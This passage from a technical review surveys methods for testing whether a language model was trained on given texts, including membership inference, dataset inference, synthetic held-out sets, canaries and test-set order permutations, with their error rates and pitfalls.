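If age is the problem, a verifier can compare texts of nearly the same age. In *SoK*, a review of membership inference on language models, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) used their own classifier and found that six common benchmarks were flawed. One of their remedies is to compare texts from just before the developer's cutoff date with texts from just after it. This borrows from regression discontinuity, a method economists use to compare, for example, students who narrowly passed an exam with students who narrowly failed.

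Meeus and colleagues tested membership inference attacks on arXiv papers from February and March 2023, just before and after OpenLLaMA's training cutoff. Much of the attacks' apparent success disappeared, and the best one identified only 2.5% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. But papers from consecutive months still differ. Das and colleagues found that the March papers were about 25 times more likely than the February ones to contain "GPT-4" or a phrase from a computer vision conference's template. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that month, and the conference's deadline had just passed.

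Zhang and colleagues accept that narrow windows reduce the shift, but they raise two other objections. The method only covers texts published shortly before the cutoff, so it is little help to a newspaper with a hundred-year archive. Some developers, including OpenAI, acknowledge that their training data contains some material from after the cutoff, so the supposed non-members may be members.

The test is also likely to be weak. A cutoff in April 2023 only means that the newest data dates from April. The developer may have copied the newspaper's website in 2022, in which case thousands of older articles are members but none from March 2023 are. The narrow window also excludes older texts, which are easier to detect because other sites have had time to copy them.

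### Unpublished drafts

An author may have unpublished drafts that no outsider could have collected, and these can serve as non-members. Maini and colleagues suggest comparing the published work with such drafts, using the drafts as the held-out set in their test for whole collections. A much lower loss on the published version than on the drafts would suggest that the developer trained on it.

The most obvious difficulty is that a final version is usually more polished than a draft, so it may be easier for a model to predict even if it was not in the training data. Zhang and colleagues think it is a more serious problem that publishing a text changes the rest of the web.

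They illustrate this with *Harry Potter*. Suppose J.K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random from a list, so that "Leo Osborne and the Philosopher's Stone" was as likely a title as the real one. (According to UK statistics, Leo and Osborne are about as common as Harry and Potter.) Suppose also that a developer removed every excerpt of the books from the training data. A verifier now compares the model's loss on the real text with its loss on the same text with "Leo Osborne" in place of "Harry Potter." The comparison seems ideal because the two versions differ only in the name, which was chosen at random.

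The model will nevertheless almost certainly assign a higher probability to the real version, because its training data still contains encyclopedia articles, reviews, news and fan fiction about Harry Potter, and nothing about Leo Osborne. The test would wrongly indicate that the developer had used the books. A fair comparison would require replacing Harry Potter with Leo Osborne everywhere on the web, including in whatever the books had inspired, and then retraining the model.

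Some authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarize their books, but Zhang and colleagues note that a model could learn to do this from a book's Wikipedia page.

The objection is much weaker for an obscure forum post than for a famous work. Few people quote or discuss the post, so publishing it hardly changes the rest of the training data, and a comparison with unpublished alternatives is more convincing. Famous works, for which the objection is strongest, are also among the most likely to end up in court.

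### Completing a text word for word

Many lawsuits rely on stronger evidence than a low loss. The plaintiffs show that the model, given the opening of a passage, produces the rest word for word. Zhang and colleagues accept this as sound evidence under certain conditions. If the verifier tries |P| prompts, and |U| different continuations were about equally plausible beforehand, then roughly

FPR ≤ |P| / |U|

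If a writer had two equally plausible options at each of 25 tokens, there would be 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible continuations. If the verifier tried 1,000 prompts, a model that had never trained on the passage would have about a 3 in 100,000 chance of producing the writer's continuation. Real prose usually offers more options, so the chance is even smaller. But a model can continue "1 2 3 4" correctly without having trained on a particular text, so a correct continuation there doesn't show that the text was used.

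The estimate depends on the continuations being about equally plausible to a model that did not train on the text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested the effect of removing text from the training data. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages, then gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded when it produced the next 25 exactly. It did so for 151,598 passages. They deleted every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch.

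The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages word for word. Liu and colleagues then used a stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the passages. This removed 31% of the training data, but the retrained model still completed about 1% of the passages, roughly 1,500.

To explain the surviving passages, Liu and colleagues searched the training data for a random selection of them and found near-copies of them all. Some came from websites that use one template for hundreds of pages, such as descriptions of family crests in which only the surname changes. After the harsher filter, most of what remained was predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case in which a model had creatively composed a passage that did not appear in some form in its training data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025)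 repeats the experiment on an OLMo 2 model with a billion parameters and also reports that many of the passages the model completes are software licences and other boilerplate.

If a model can complete a long, distinctive passage, that is therefore still good evidence that the developer trained on the passage or on something very close to it, but it does not identify the source. If Grok recited a court opinion, this would not show that xAI had copied it from Justia, because the same opinion is on the court's own website. A newspaper would have similar trouble showing that a paragraph was copied from its site if dozens of other sites had quoted it.

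Claims that a text was excluded from training are hard to judge in both directions. A developer may honestly have deleted a book and still have a model that recites its famous lines. A dishonest developer could train on an altered copy of a book that a search for the original would miss. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on altered versions of a text that shared no run of tokens of a given length with the original, and the models still learned to complete the original. A search of the training data for shared runs of that length would have found nothing. Larger models were more successful, across sizes from 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters.

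Liu and colleagues think the underlying problem is the definition of a member, and suggest that tests should consider groups of similar texts instead of single sequences. Such tests would better suit a regulator worried about dangerous knowledge, who has little reason to care whether the model learned it from an original document or a near-copy. But the difference matters to a rights holder who needs to prove that a developer copied a particular file.

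### When the verifier can retrain the model or gets a random split

Zhang and colleagues' argument applies to outsiders. They consider membership inference sound when researchers control the training and can repeat it without the text, as in tests of privacy protections. A regulator with legal powers might gain similar control, for example by requiring the developer to train reference models.

Training models without the text would solve the problem in principle, but it would be very expensive. If the verifier trains n such models and the test flags none of them, the verifier can be 95% confident only that the false positive rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 models. LiRA needs fewer, but its claims about very rare errors depend on its normal curves being accurate far from their centres. Using smaller models instead does not help much either,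 because a low error rate on one model does not guarantee a low rate on another.

A test with a known error rate can still miss most members. Even with a nearly perfect reference model, Banaei and colleagues identified only 3.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%.

A random split takes much less computation. The developer randomly holds out part of its data before training, then gives the verifier samples of both parts afterwards. The two groups differ only by chance, so the verifier can measure how often the test wrongly flags texts of this kind on the developer's actual model, without training any models. Das and colleagues recommend this for research and point to DataComp-LM, a public project that drew its training data at random from a pool of 240 trillion tokens and trained models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. If the developer filters the training data after drawing it, it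 has to filter the held-out texts in the same way.

The split covers only data that the developer admits to having. If the developer denies collecting a newspaper's archive, the archive is not in the pool, and the error rate on other texts may not apply to it.

The verifier must also trust that the split was random and that the non-members stayed out of training. In *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer who knows the audit texts in advance can weaken the signal by training on them or on similar texts. This can also happen by accident, because real datasets contain many near-duplicates. Official splits may be less random than they look. Cebere and colleagues examined a collection of wildlife photographs whose test set supposedly matched its training set, and classifiers given only the images told the two apart with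 an AUC of up to 0.847.

### Correcting for the shift with causal methods

Without a random split, a verifier can try to correct the comparison afterwards. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) treats the inclusion of a text in the training data like a medical treatment, with the membership score as the outcome. Training many models and flipping a coin to decide whether each text is included is a randomized trial. Comparing old members with new non-members is an observational study, like comparing patients who chose to take a drug with patients who did not. The two groups differ in other ways, and medical statisticians have standard methods for adjusting for these differences.

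The correction starts with a classifier that looks only at the texts and estimates the probability π that a text with those features is a member. This is called the propensity score. The verifier then gives more weight to the non-members that look like members:

effect of training = average member score − (1/n₁) × sum over non-members of [π/(1 − π)] × score

where n₁ is the number of members. Suppose there are 100 members, of which 90 are written in an older style and 10 in a newer one, and 100 non-members with the proportions reversed. Without training on them, the model gives older texts a loss of 2.0 and newer ones a loss of 2.6. Training on a text lowers its loss by 0.02.

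| | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Members | 2.04 |
| Non-members, unweighted | 2.54 |
| Non-members, weighted | 2.06 |

The raw difference is 0.50, and nearly all of it comes from the style. π is 0.9 for an older text, so each older non-member has a weight of 9 and each newer one has a weight of 1/9. With these weights, the difference shrinks to the true effect, 0.02.

Even and colleagues tested the correction on a case where they knew the right answer. They fine-tuned a small Pythia model on half of the titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration. The loss separated these titles from those of the second Trump administration with an AUC above 0.95. The correction lowered the AUC to about 0.6, which matched the result when the other half of the Biden titles were the non-members. On a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters, the correction removed most of the apparent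 signal for arXiv papers, GitHub code and biomedical papers. It changed the results less for Wikipedia and two other sources, where the shift was weaker.

Cebere and colleagues, a team that includes several of the same researchers, apply a similar idea to privacy audits, which estimate how much a model's behaviour reveals about whether any one record was in its training data. If the known members are books from before 2020 and the known non-members are books from after 2023, an auditor can guess correctly from the vocabulary alone, so a naive audit would find a leak even in a program that ignores its data. Their correction therefore counts a correct guess only with some probability. For a text that looks like a member, that probability is (1 − π)/π, where π is the probability that the text is a member, judged from the text alone. If π is 0.5, the guess always counts, but if π is 0.99, it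 counts about 1% of the time.

Cebere and colleagues audited a GPT-2 model after 37 and after 150 training passes over a set of Wikipedia texts. For non-members, meaning texts the model was not trained on, they used passages generated by a second model. They report a lower bound on a leakage measure called μ, which is 0 when the model leaks nothing.

| Passes over the data | Without correction | With correction |
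|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.73 | 0.17 to 0.21 |
| 150 | 1.86 | 0.67 to 0.76 |

The ranges cover the results from six different propensity classifiers. The corrected figures still rise with longer training on the same texts, as one would expect from real memorization.

Both methods need some non-members that resemble the members. Cebere and colleagues looked at an earlier setup that compared Enron emails, which are part of the Pile, with a collection of spam. Classifiers could tell the two apart with an AUC of about 0.98 without using the language model. After the correction, the lower bound on leakage fell to 0, so the comparison could no longer show whether the model had memorized anything. The problem is worse for *Harry Potter*, because no unpublished book has a comparable amount of fan fiction and commentary about it.

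The correction also requires texts that the verifier already knows were in the training data, and it estimates an average over them. A verifier can use it to estimate how much of a test's past success was due to distribution shift, but not to determine whether one disputed article was in the data.

The result also depends on the propensity classifier. A classifier that exaggerates the shift only makes the audit more cautious, but one that misses part of it leads the auditor to mistake a difference between the texts for evidence of training. Nobody can prove that a classifier has found every difference, so Cebere and colleagues advise auditors to publish the classifier with the result. Sceptics, such as a developer accused of training on the data, can then try to build a better one.

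## Testing whether a whole collection was used

A newspaper that accuses a developer of training on its work usually has thousands of articles to test. Training on one article may lower the model's loss on it too little to notice, but the average effect over thousands of articles is much easier to measure, because chance differences between them largely cancel out. Dataset inference compares the average score of the suspected collection with the average score of similar texts the developer did not use. *Excess Separability* (2026), a study of leaked benchmark questions, describes this as "a different and much easier statistical problem" than judging a single text. The result still depends on how well the two sets of texts match.

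### Disputes over copied classifiers

Researchers first developed dataset inference to catch stolen models. *Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) considers a company that trains a classifier, such as a program that labels photographs, on private images and sells access to it. A competitor can copy the classifier by sending it many images and training a new model on the answers, or it might steal the model or the training images. Some companies had tried to prove such thefts by training their models to give odd responses to secret inputs, but a copy does not always inherit these responses. Maini and colleagues reasoned that every copy must inherit something from the original training data, since the knowledge gained from that data is what the thief wants.

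A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each label. Their method relies on the fact that training pushes the boundaries of these regions away from the training images. To estimate how far an image lies from a boundary, the owner adds random noise to it in small steps until the suspect model changes its label. The owner does this in 30 random directions per image, and a small neural network turns the 30 distances into one score. A t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain, then compares the scores of the owner's private images with those of public images. The test can return only "stolen" or "inconclusive," so it cannot show that a model was not stolen.

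Maini and colleagues also proved, for a simplified linear classifier, why pooling should work. Suppose that each of m training examples contains D dimensions of pure noise. Then

accuracy on one example = Φ(√(D/2m))

accuracy on the whole training set = Φ(√D/(2√2))

Under these formulas, the accuracy of a test on one example falls towards 50% as the training set grows, while the accuracy of a test on the whole set does not depend on the set's size. With 50,000 examples and 900 noise dimensions, the first test is right 54% of the time, and the second is wrong about once in 10²⁶ tries.

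In experiments on standard image collections, the owner could detect most kinds of theft with 95% confidence by showing ten private images, and with 99% confidence by showing fewer than 50. Maini and colleagues tried to keep the number of images low because the owner has to send each one to the suspected thief.

Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, showed that the test can accuse an innocent competitor. They used the same linear classifier, in a version where the useful signal is weak, and supposed that a competitor had trained on separate data of the same kind. If the owner reveals k of its m examples, then

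false positive rate = 1 − Φ(√(kD) / (2√(2m)))

With 50,000 examples and ten noise dimensions, the rate is 49% if the owner reveals ten examples, 31% if it reveals 10,000, and still 13% if it reveals all of them. A hospital or an insurer could not lawfully disclose its records on the scale needed to lower the rate this way. More noise dimensions would also lower the rate, but they would make the classifier much less accurate. Its accuracy could reach 99.9% with ten noise dimensions but at most 62% with 1,000.

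For neural networks, revealing more images strengthened the false evidence against an innocent model. Szyller and colleagues split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, into two halves. They trained the owner's classifier on one half and an innocent competitor's on the other. With ten revealed images, the test wrongly flagged the competitor's model with a p-value of about 10⁻⁸, meaning that chance alone would almost never produce such a difference. The p-value fell further as they revealed up to 100 images. The 2021 experiments did not detect this because their innocent model was trained on the same public images that the scoring network used as examples of non-members.

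The test can also miss a theft. A thief who steals the training data can train the copy to be less sensitive to small changes in an image, which hides the distances that the test measures. The p-value then rose to 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and 0.43 on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 categories, so the test did not detect the theft. This training also reduced the copy's accuracy, from 92% to 86% on CIFAR-10 and from 73% to 60% on CIFAR-100.

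### How many texts a pooled test needs

Language models have no such boundaries, but a verifier can pool the scores from the earlier sections instead. Suppose that members and non-members have scores with the same spread, and that their averages differ by d standard deviations. The number of texts needed in each group is then

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² / d²

Here z₁ depends on the false positive rate and z₂ on the chance of detecting real use. The value of z₁ is 3.09 for a false positive rate of 0.1%, and z₂ is 1.645 for a 95% chance of detection. With these values and a d of 0.1, the verifier needs about 4,500 texts from the suspected collection and as many known non-members. A difference this small is no use for judging a single text, because a test with the same false positive rate would detect only about one member in 700.

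| Difference between averages (standard deviations) | AUC for a single text | Texts needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 17,900 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 4,500 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 1,120 |
| 0.66 | 0.68 | 100 |

The last row corresponds to the best average AUC that Shi and colleagues found on matched texts. When the averages do not differ, as with their academic papers, no number of texts is enough.

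Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many texts. For example, if a developer trained on only half of a newspaper's archive, the average difference over the archive is half as large, so the verifier would need 17,900 articles instead of 4,500.

The same formula applies to differences that have nothing to do with training. Suppose the developer never used the archive, but the archive's articles score 0.1 standard deviations better than the comparison texts because their prose is slightly simpler. With 4,500 texts in each group, the verifier would accuse the developer 95% of the time. Adding more texts increases the risk of a false accusation. If the shift is only 0.05, the risk is 24% with 4,500 texts in each group and 97% with 20,000. Banaei and colleagues also warn, in discussing their controlled experiment on OLMo 2, that differences between kinds of text do not disappear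 when a verifier tests more documents.

### The procedure for language models

In 2024, Maini and colleagues adapted dataset inference to language models. In their example, an author suspects that a developer trained on her books and takes her claim to a neutral arbiter, such as a law enforcement agency, which can obtain the model's loss on any text. The test has four steps:

1. The author provides a suspect set, such as passages from her published books, and a held-out set that the developer cannot have seen, such as unpublished drafts. The arbiter divides each set at random into a part A and a part B.
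2. The arbiter computes 52 membership scores for every text in both parts A. They include the loss, Min-K%, the zlib ratio, comparisons with other models, and the change in the loss when someone adds typos or swaps words for synonyms. Many of them overlap.
3. A linear regression on the A texts learns to predict 0 for suspect texts and 1 for held-out texts. It gives each score a weight, and the weighted sum becomes a single combined score.
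4. The arbiter computes the combined score for up to 1,000 texts from each part B. A t-test then checks whether the suspect texts have a lower average than the held-out texts.

The arbiter needs separate B texts because a regression with 52 weights will always find some accidental differences between the A texts, and those differences should not carry over to new texts.

The regression is useful because no single score worked on every kind of text. Synonym swaps, for example, worked well on philosophy papers but did worse than guessing on medical abstracts.

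Maini and colleagues repeated the test with ten random divisions into A and B and combined the p-values:

p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀)

This rule is strict because the combined value can never be lower than the largest of the ten. If all ten were equal, each would have to be about 0.01 for the combined value to fall below 0.1.

They tried the procedure on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, and 20 subsets of the Pile. With 1,000 texts, the p-value was below their threshold of 0.1 for every training subset, and often around 10⁻³⁰ or less. About 100 texts were enough for more than half of the subsets. To check for false positives, they split each subset's validation texts, which the models had not trained on, into two groups of 500 and compared them. The p-value was above 0.5 every time.

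These results suggested that dataset inference could overcome the weakness of single-text tests, but they came from a small number of checks under favourable conditions. Twenty checks without a false positive are compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to 14%. The two groups in each check were also random halves of the same held-out data, and few outside accusers could obtain groups that well matched.

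The very low p-values are also a little suspicious. With 1,000 texts in each group, a p-value of 10⁻³⁰ means that the groups' average combined scores differ by about half a standard deviation, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.64 for single texts. Min-K% had an AUC of about 0.4 on the Pile's arXiv papers, so the held-out papers tended to look more like members than the real members did. Training cannot explain this, but the regression can still use the difference by giving the score a negative weight. Some of the p-values may therefore partly reflect differences between the samples that have nothing to do with training.

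### One blogger's posts

Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, tested the procedure on suspect and held-out texts matched about as closely as an author could hope for. They collected 1,400 posts on similar topics by a single blogger, shuffled them, and fine-tuned a small Pythia model on 450 of them for one pass. They then ran dataset inference on posts that the model had not been trained on, using other such posts as the held-out set.

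The test gave a false positive in every setting. The p-value was 0.002 with five passages from each post and below 0.001 with 10 to 25. The two sets differed very little. A classifier trained to tell them apart from the text alone had an AUC of 0.52 with five passages per post and 0.59 with 25.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the result to the posts' different subjects, which bring different words into each set. The t-test aggravates this problem because it treats passages from the same post as independent. Suppose that a verifier takes 100 passages from each of 45 books, and that only 5% of the variation in scores comes from differences between books. The 4,500 passages then contain as much information as about 760 independent ones, and a test with a nominal false positive rate of 0.1% has an actual rate of about 10%. The verifier can avoid this error by treating each book or post as one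 observation, but then has far fewer observations for detecting a small effect.

An unscrupulous author could also exploit the problem by choosing held-out texts that differ from the published ones, so the arbiter would have to check independently that the two sets match.

### Synthetic held-out text

Few authors keep a large set of unpublished texts, and if an author reveals one, it may end up in the next model's training data. Zhao and colleagues therefore generate the held-out set with another language model.

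The researchers cut the suspected documents into passages of at most 64 tokens, shuffle them, and fine-tune a generator, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, on some of the passages. They then split each remaining passage in two and have the generator write a new ending for the first half. The real endings are the suspect set and the generated endings are the held-out set. Because each pair shares an opening, the two sets are closely matched in subject and position.

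The invented endings worked much better than GPT-4's paraphrases of the texts. A classifier could recognize the paraphrases with an AUC of 0.99, partly because GPT-4 overused words like "remarkable" and "moreover." The AUC for the invented endings was 0.52. But the blog experiment had failed with a difference of that size, so a correction was still necessary.

The correction uses two classifiers to distinguish real endings from invented ones. One uses only the text, and the other also uses the suspect model's membership scores. The scores should add little unless the model trained on the texts, in which case the second classifier should do better. A t-test checks whether it does. Zhao and colleagues also required all the weights on the membership scores to be positive, so that the test could not benefit from differences in the wrong direction.

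This gave a p-value of 0.01 for the blog posts that the model had trained on and 0.13 for the others, so both results were correct at a threshold of 0.05. The method was also correct for both the training and held-out data from 16 subsets of the Pile, using a Pythia model of about a billion parameters. However, four of the 16 held-out sets had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, so the threshold of 0.1 that Maini and colleagues used in 2024 would have wrongly identified all four as training data.

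A model may also predict the real endings of famous works like *Harry Potter* better than synthetic ones just because it trained on pages about the books. The text-only classifier cannot correct for this because the difference appears only in the suspect model's scores.

### A test on 25 models

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested both versions of dataset inference on 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters, to see whether they could show that a developer had trained on a public benchmark. Such benchmarks are often much smaller than the collections in earlier experiments. The paper also tested CoDeC, which places another text from the same dataset before each text and counts how often this lowers the model's confidence. A model that has already learned a dataset should gain little from seeing an example of it.

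Only 201 of the 335 results (60%) were correct. The table gives the number of correct results for each method, with inconclusive results counted as wrong.

| Models and data | Dataset inference with real held-out text | Dataset inference with synthetic held-out text | CoDeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, four subsets of the Pile | 28 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| OLMo 2, three public benchmarks | 12 of 18 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 18 |
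| Medical models, two sets of exam questions | 18 of 28 | Not tested | 11 of 28 |
| Polish models, three fine-tuning datasets | 47 of 66 | Not tested | 35 of 66 |
| All | 105 of 144 | 25 of 47 | 71 of 144 |

The original method did well on the Pile, where it had a properly matched held-out set. For the benchmarks, Zarzecki and colleagues used the official test questions as the held-out set for the official training questions. The method correctly identified GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, as training data for OLMo 2. But it also identified MMLU, a general knowledge test, and DROP, a reading test, as training data for all three sizes of OLMo 2, though AI2 had not used the training questions of either. These errors probably occurred because the training and test questions of these benchmarks differ in difficulty or style.

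The method often failed to detect small specialist datasets that had been used in training. It did not detect MedQA-USMLE, a set of medical licensing questions, in any of the seven medical models.

The synthetic method got 13 of 15 answers right on the benchmarks, only one more than a method that never flagged any data as used in training would have got. On the Pile, it did worse than never flagging anything. For posts from the forum Hacker News, it missed the training data and flagged the held-out data at all four model sizes.

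The generator was the main problem. Trained on only 2,000 documents, it wrote endings that the text-only classifier recognized with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.90. When Zarzecki and colleagues used synthetic sets released by Zhao and colleagues, whose generator was trained on nearly all of each subset, the AUCs fell to 0.51 to 0.57. The method then got 23 of 32 results right, with no false accusations. It still missed the training data from Common Crawl (web pages) and Stack Exchange at every size, although Zhao and colleagues had detected both. The method therefore needs a large collection, and even then seems sensitive to the setup.

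Zarzecki and colleagues also ran the original method on models whose developers have not fully disclosed their training data: Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2. It flagged most of them on at least some benchmarks. On GSM8K, it flagged every family except Gemma 3, and Zarzecki and colleagues infer that Google probably did not train on those problems. The method's false positives on OLMo 2 make its positive results for the other models hard to interpret.

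### Tests that need only generated text

All of the language-model methods described so far need token probabilities. A verifier who can see only the model's text has to estimate them from repeated answers. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) reports that, on open models, such estimates matched or beat many tests with direct access to the probabilities. A verifier could pool these estimates like any other score.

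In *Hey, That's My Data!*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead use the fine-tuning services that some developers sell. In their method, CatShift, the owner of a collection cuts each text in half and asks the model to complete some of the first halves. The owner then pays to fine-tune the model on other texts from the collection, asks for the same completions again, and measures how much they have changed. The owner repeats the test with a collection that the developer cannot have used. Xiong and colleagues expect a larger change for texts from the training data, because fine-tuning revives patterns that the model has already learned.

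The CatShift experiments used 600 texts for fine-tuning and about 1,000 for testing. On a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, CatShift detected 15 of the Pile's 22 subsets at a threshold of 0.1, with no false positives. Ranking collections by their p-values gave an AUC of 0.979 for separating training sets from held-out sets, compared with 0.789 for the 2024 procedure. These AUCs are for whole collections, so they cannot be compared with AUCs for single texts.

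The evidence on commercial models is weaker. On GPT-3.5, CatShift produced a p-value of 0.00006 for books that OpenAI's models had memorized and 0.71 for newer books. The books came from BookMIA, a benchmark on which Das and colleagues beat the published attacks without querying a model, so the difference may come from the books' age. The test cost about $156 per collection and requires the owner to upload hundreds of its texts to the company it suspects, which also controls the fine-tuning service.

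*Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies datasets of questions and answers, which developers use to turn a model into an assistant. A model's answers can closely resemble those in a dataset it never trained on, so simply counting close matches can mislead. Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on a dataset that the software company Databricks had published after the model's training cutoff, and the model's answers closely resembled 620 of the 9,157 reference answers in four categories. Some questions, such as a riddle about the third daughter of Alice's parents, have only one sensible answer. After Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the dataset, the number of close matches rose to 1,490.

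To interpret such counts, the verifier builds two sets of reference models on their own machines, one fine-tuned on the disputed dataset and one not. The verifier then selects the questions that best distinguish the two sets and checks which set the suspect model resembles more. The reported tests had no errors with data from different distributions and only a few when the data came from the same distribution. The method became unreliable when a developer had used less than half of the dataset. Training the reference models is feasible for a fine-tuning dataset but far more expensive for data that a developer used only in pre-training.

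### How much of the collection, and which documents

A positive result does not say how much of the collection the developer used. This can matter in court, because American fair use law considers how much of a work someone copied. Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, estimate the proportion for image generators. They treat the scores in the suspected collection as a mixture:

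scores in the collection = π × (scores of members) + (1 − π) × (scores of non-members)

Łapacz and colleagues estimate π, the share of the collection that the developer used. To learn how non-members (images not used in training) score, they use a different kind of image generator to produce variations of the suspected images. They also pass the originals through part of that generator, so that both sets contain the same subtle artefacts. They then estimate π with standard statistical methods. On one model with 1.5 billion parameters, the estimates were off by 0.058 on average. Testing 1,000 images took about 43 minutes on one graphics processor, whereas training a single reference model would have taken more than 1,500 hours. They did not test collections that the developer had not used at all, so their method measures how much of a collection was used after another test has established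 that some of it was.

A positive result also does not show where the developer got the texts. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) argues that, because of near-copies, a high score cannot prove a copyright or licensing claim about a particular record. Pooling does not remove this problem. When hundreds of newspapers print the same news agency's reports, a test on one newspaper's copies could be positive even if the developer took the reports from the others.

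A court or regulator may also want a list of the documents that the developer used. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) combines a test of the whole collection with such a list, and limits the expected share of its entries that are false accusations. Such a limit can make the list very short. When half of the candidates were members, Banaei and colleagues could identify only 48 of 1,982 arXiv papers under a set limit on false accusations, even with a nearly perfect reference model.

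## Tests whose false positive rate can be calculated

An outside verifier cannot measure how often a test would wrongly flag an ordinary article, because that would require many models trained without the article. A data owner can avoid this problem by adding something random to the text before the developer collects it. The false positive rate then depends on a random draw that the owner controls, and anyone can calculate the rate without knowing the model or its training data.

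### Random strings

A **canary** is a random string planted in data to test whether a model was trained on it. Zhang and colleagues reject ordinary membership inference as proof but accept canaries. In their example, a news publisher adds a random nine-digit identifier to each article it posts, chosen from a billion equally likely possibilities. To test a model, the publisher computes the model's loss on every possible identifier and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the real identifier is among the k lowest, the publisher concludes that the developer trained on the article.

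Suppose that the developer did not. The model would then be the same whichever identifier the publisher had drawn. Take that model as given and rank all N identifiers. At most k of them can be among the k lowest, and the publisher drew each identifier with probability 1/N. The chance that it drew one of those k is therefore

false positive rate ≤ k/N

The bound holds for every model that the developer could have trained, and so on average over them, which means nobody has to retrain anything to calculate it. If the publisher makes an accusation only when the real identifier ranks first, the chance of a false accusation is at most one in a billion. If it accepts any rank up to 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. A model might by accident give some identifier a very low loss without having seen it, but this misleads the publisher only if that identifier is its own.

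Calculating a billion losses takes a lot of compute, so the publisher can instead draw 999 other identifiers at random and rank its own among the 1,000. If its identifier ranks first, the test has a false positive rate of 0.1%. That is too high for testing many articles separately, since 10,000 tests would produce about ten false accusations. If the publisher ranks against the full billion, the chance of even one false accusation in 10,000 tests is at most one in 100,000.

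The bound holds only if the draw did not affect the rest of the training data. The hero's name in *Harry Potter* fails this condition because it appears all over the web. A meaningless string meets it fairly easily, especially if the publisher hides it in the web page's code, where crawlers collect it but readers don't see it.

The guarantee in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* depends on finding non-members that match the tested documents. A tester who draws a string at random can use the undrawn strings as the matching non-members.

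The developer, however, has to trust that the draw was random. A dishonest publisher could look for a string to which the model already gives a low loss and claim to have planted it. To prevent this, the publisher can register a **commitment** when it posts the article, which is a cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the string without revealing it. The commitment does not prove that the publisher drew the string at random, so a neutral party should make the draw.

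### Testing with generated text alone

Ranking strings by their loss requires token probabilities. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2025) presents a version that needs only the model's text output. A trusted third party gives the data owner K random marks. The owner picks one at random, registers a commitment to it, plants it in the documents and keeps the others unused.

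Each mark is a sequence of invisible characters, so the text looks the same. It has two halves, a cue and a reply, which the owner places in different parts of a document. To test a model, the owner gives it text containing the cue and counts how often it produces the reply. The owner then does the same with the unused marks. If the planted mark ranks among the top k, the false positive rate is again at most k/K.

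Li and colleagues fine-tuned two models with 7 billion parameters on sets of 1,000 blog posts, poems or news articles, marking 40 documents in each set (60 in one case). They detected 29 of 30 planted marks. The models never produced the reply tied to an unused mark in more than 100,000 attempts. Detection depended strongly on the number of marked documents. On blog posts, one of the models gave the right reply to 6% of the prompts when 30 posts were marked, 28% when 40 were and 43% when 50 were.

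These results are for fine-tuning with adapters, which trains a small number of additional weights. Li and colleagues do not claim that the method works for pre-training, where a few dozen documents would be a far smaller part of the data.

### The order of a test set

Once a dataset is public, its owner can no longer plant a canary in it, but it may already contain something equivalent. A benchmark is a list of questions whose order often has no meaning. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses this order as the random element. If a developer trained on the file, the model may have learned which question follows which, in which case it will assign the published order a higher probability than other orders.

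The verifier computes the probability that the model gives to the whole file in its published order, shuffles the questions m times and computes the probability each time. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled orders at least as probable as the published one) / (m + 1)

With 100 shuffles, the p-value cannot fall below 1/101, or about 0.01. To get much smaller values, Oren and colleagues split the file into 50 blocks and shuffled the questions within each block. A t-test then checks whether the published order is on average more probable than the shuffled ones. The guarantee for this version is approximate rather than exact, and it improves as the number of blocks grows.

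Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20.2 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia, and inserted ten test sets of about 500 to 1,500 questions. Their test did not detect the test sets that appeared once in the data, with p-values of 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48. For the three test sets that appeared ten times, the p-values were 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or lower. In another experiment with one to seven copies, the test detected some test sets at two copies and became reliable at around four.

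Oren and colleagues also tested four public models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, on eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on a set of school science questions. They warn against reading much into it, since dozens of tests will sometimes produce a low value by chance.

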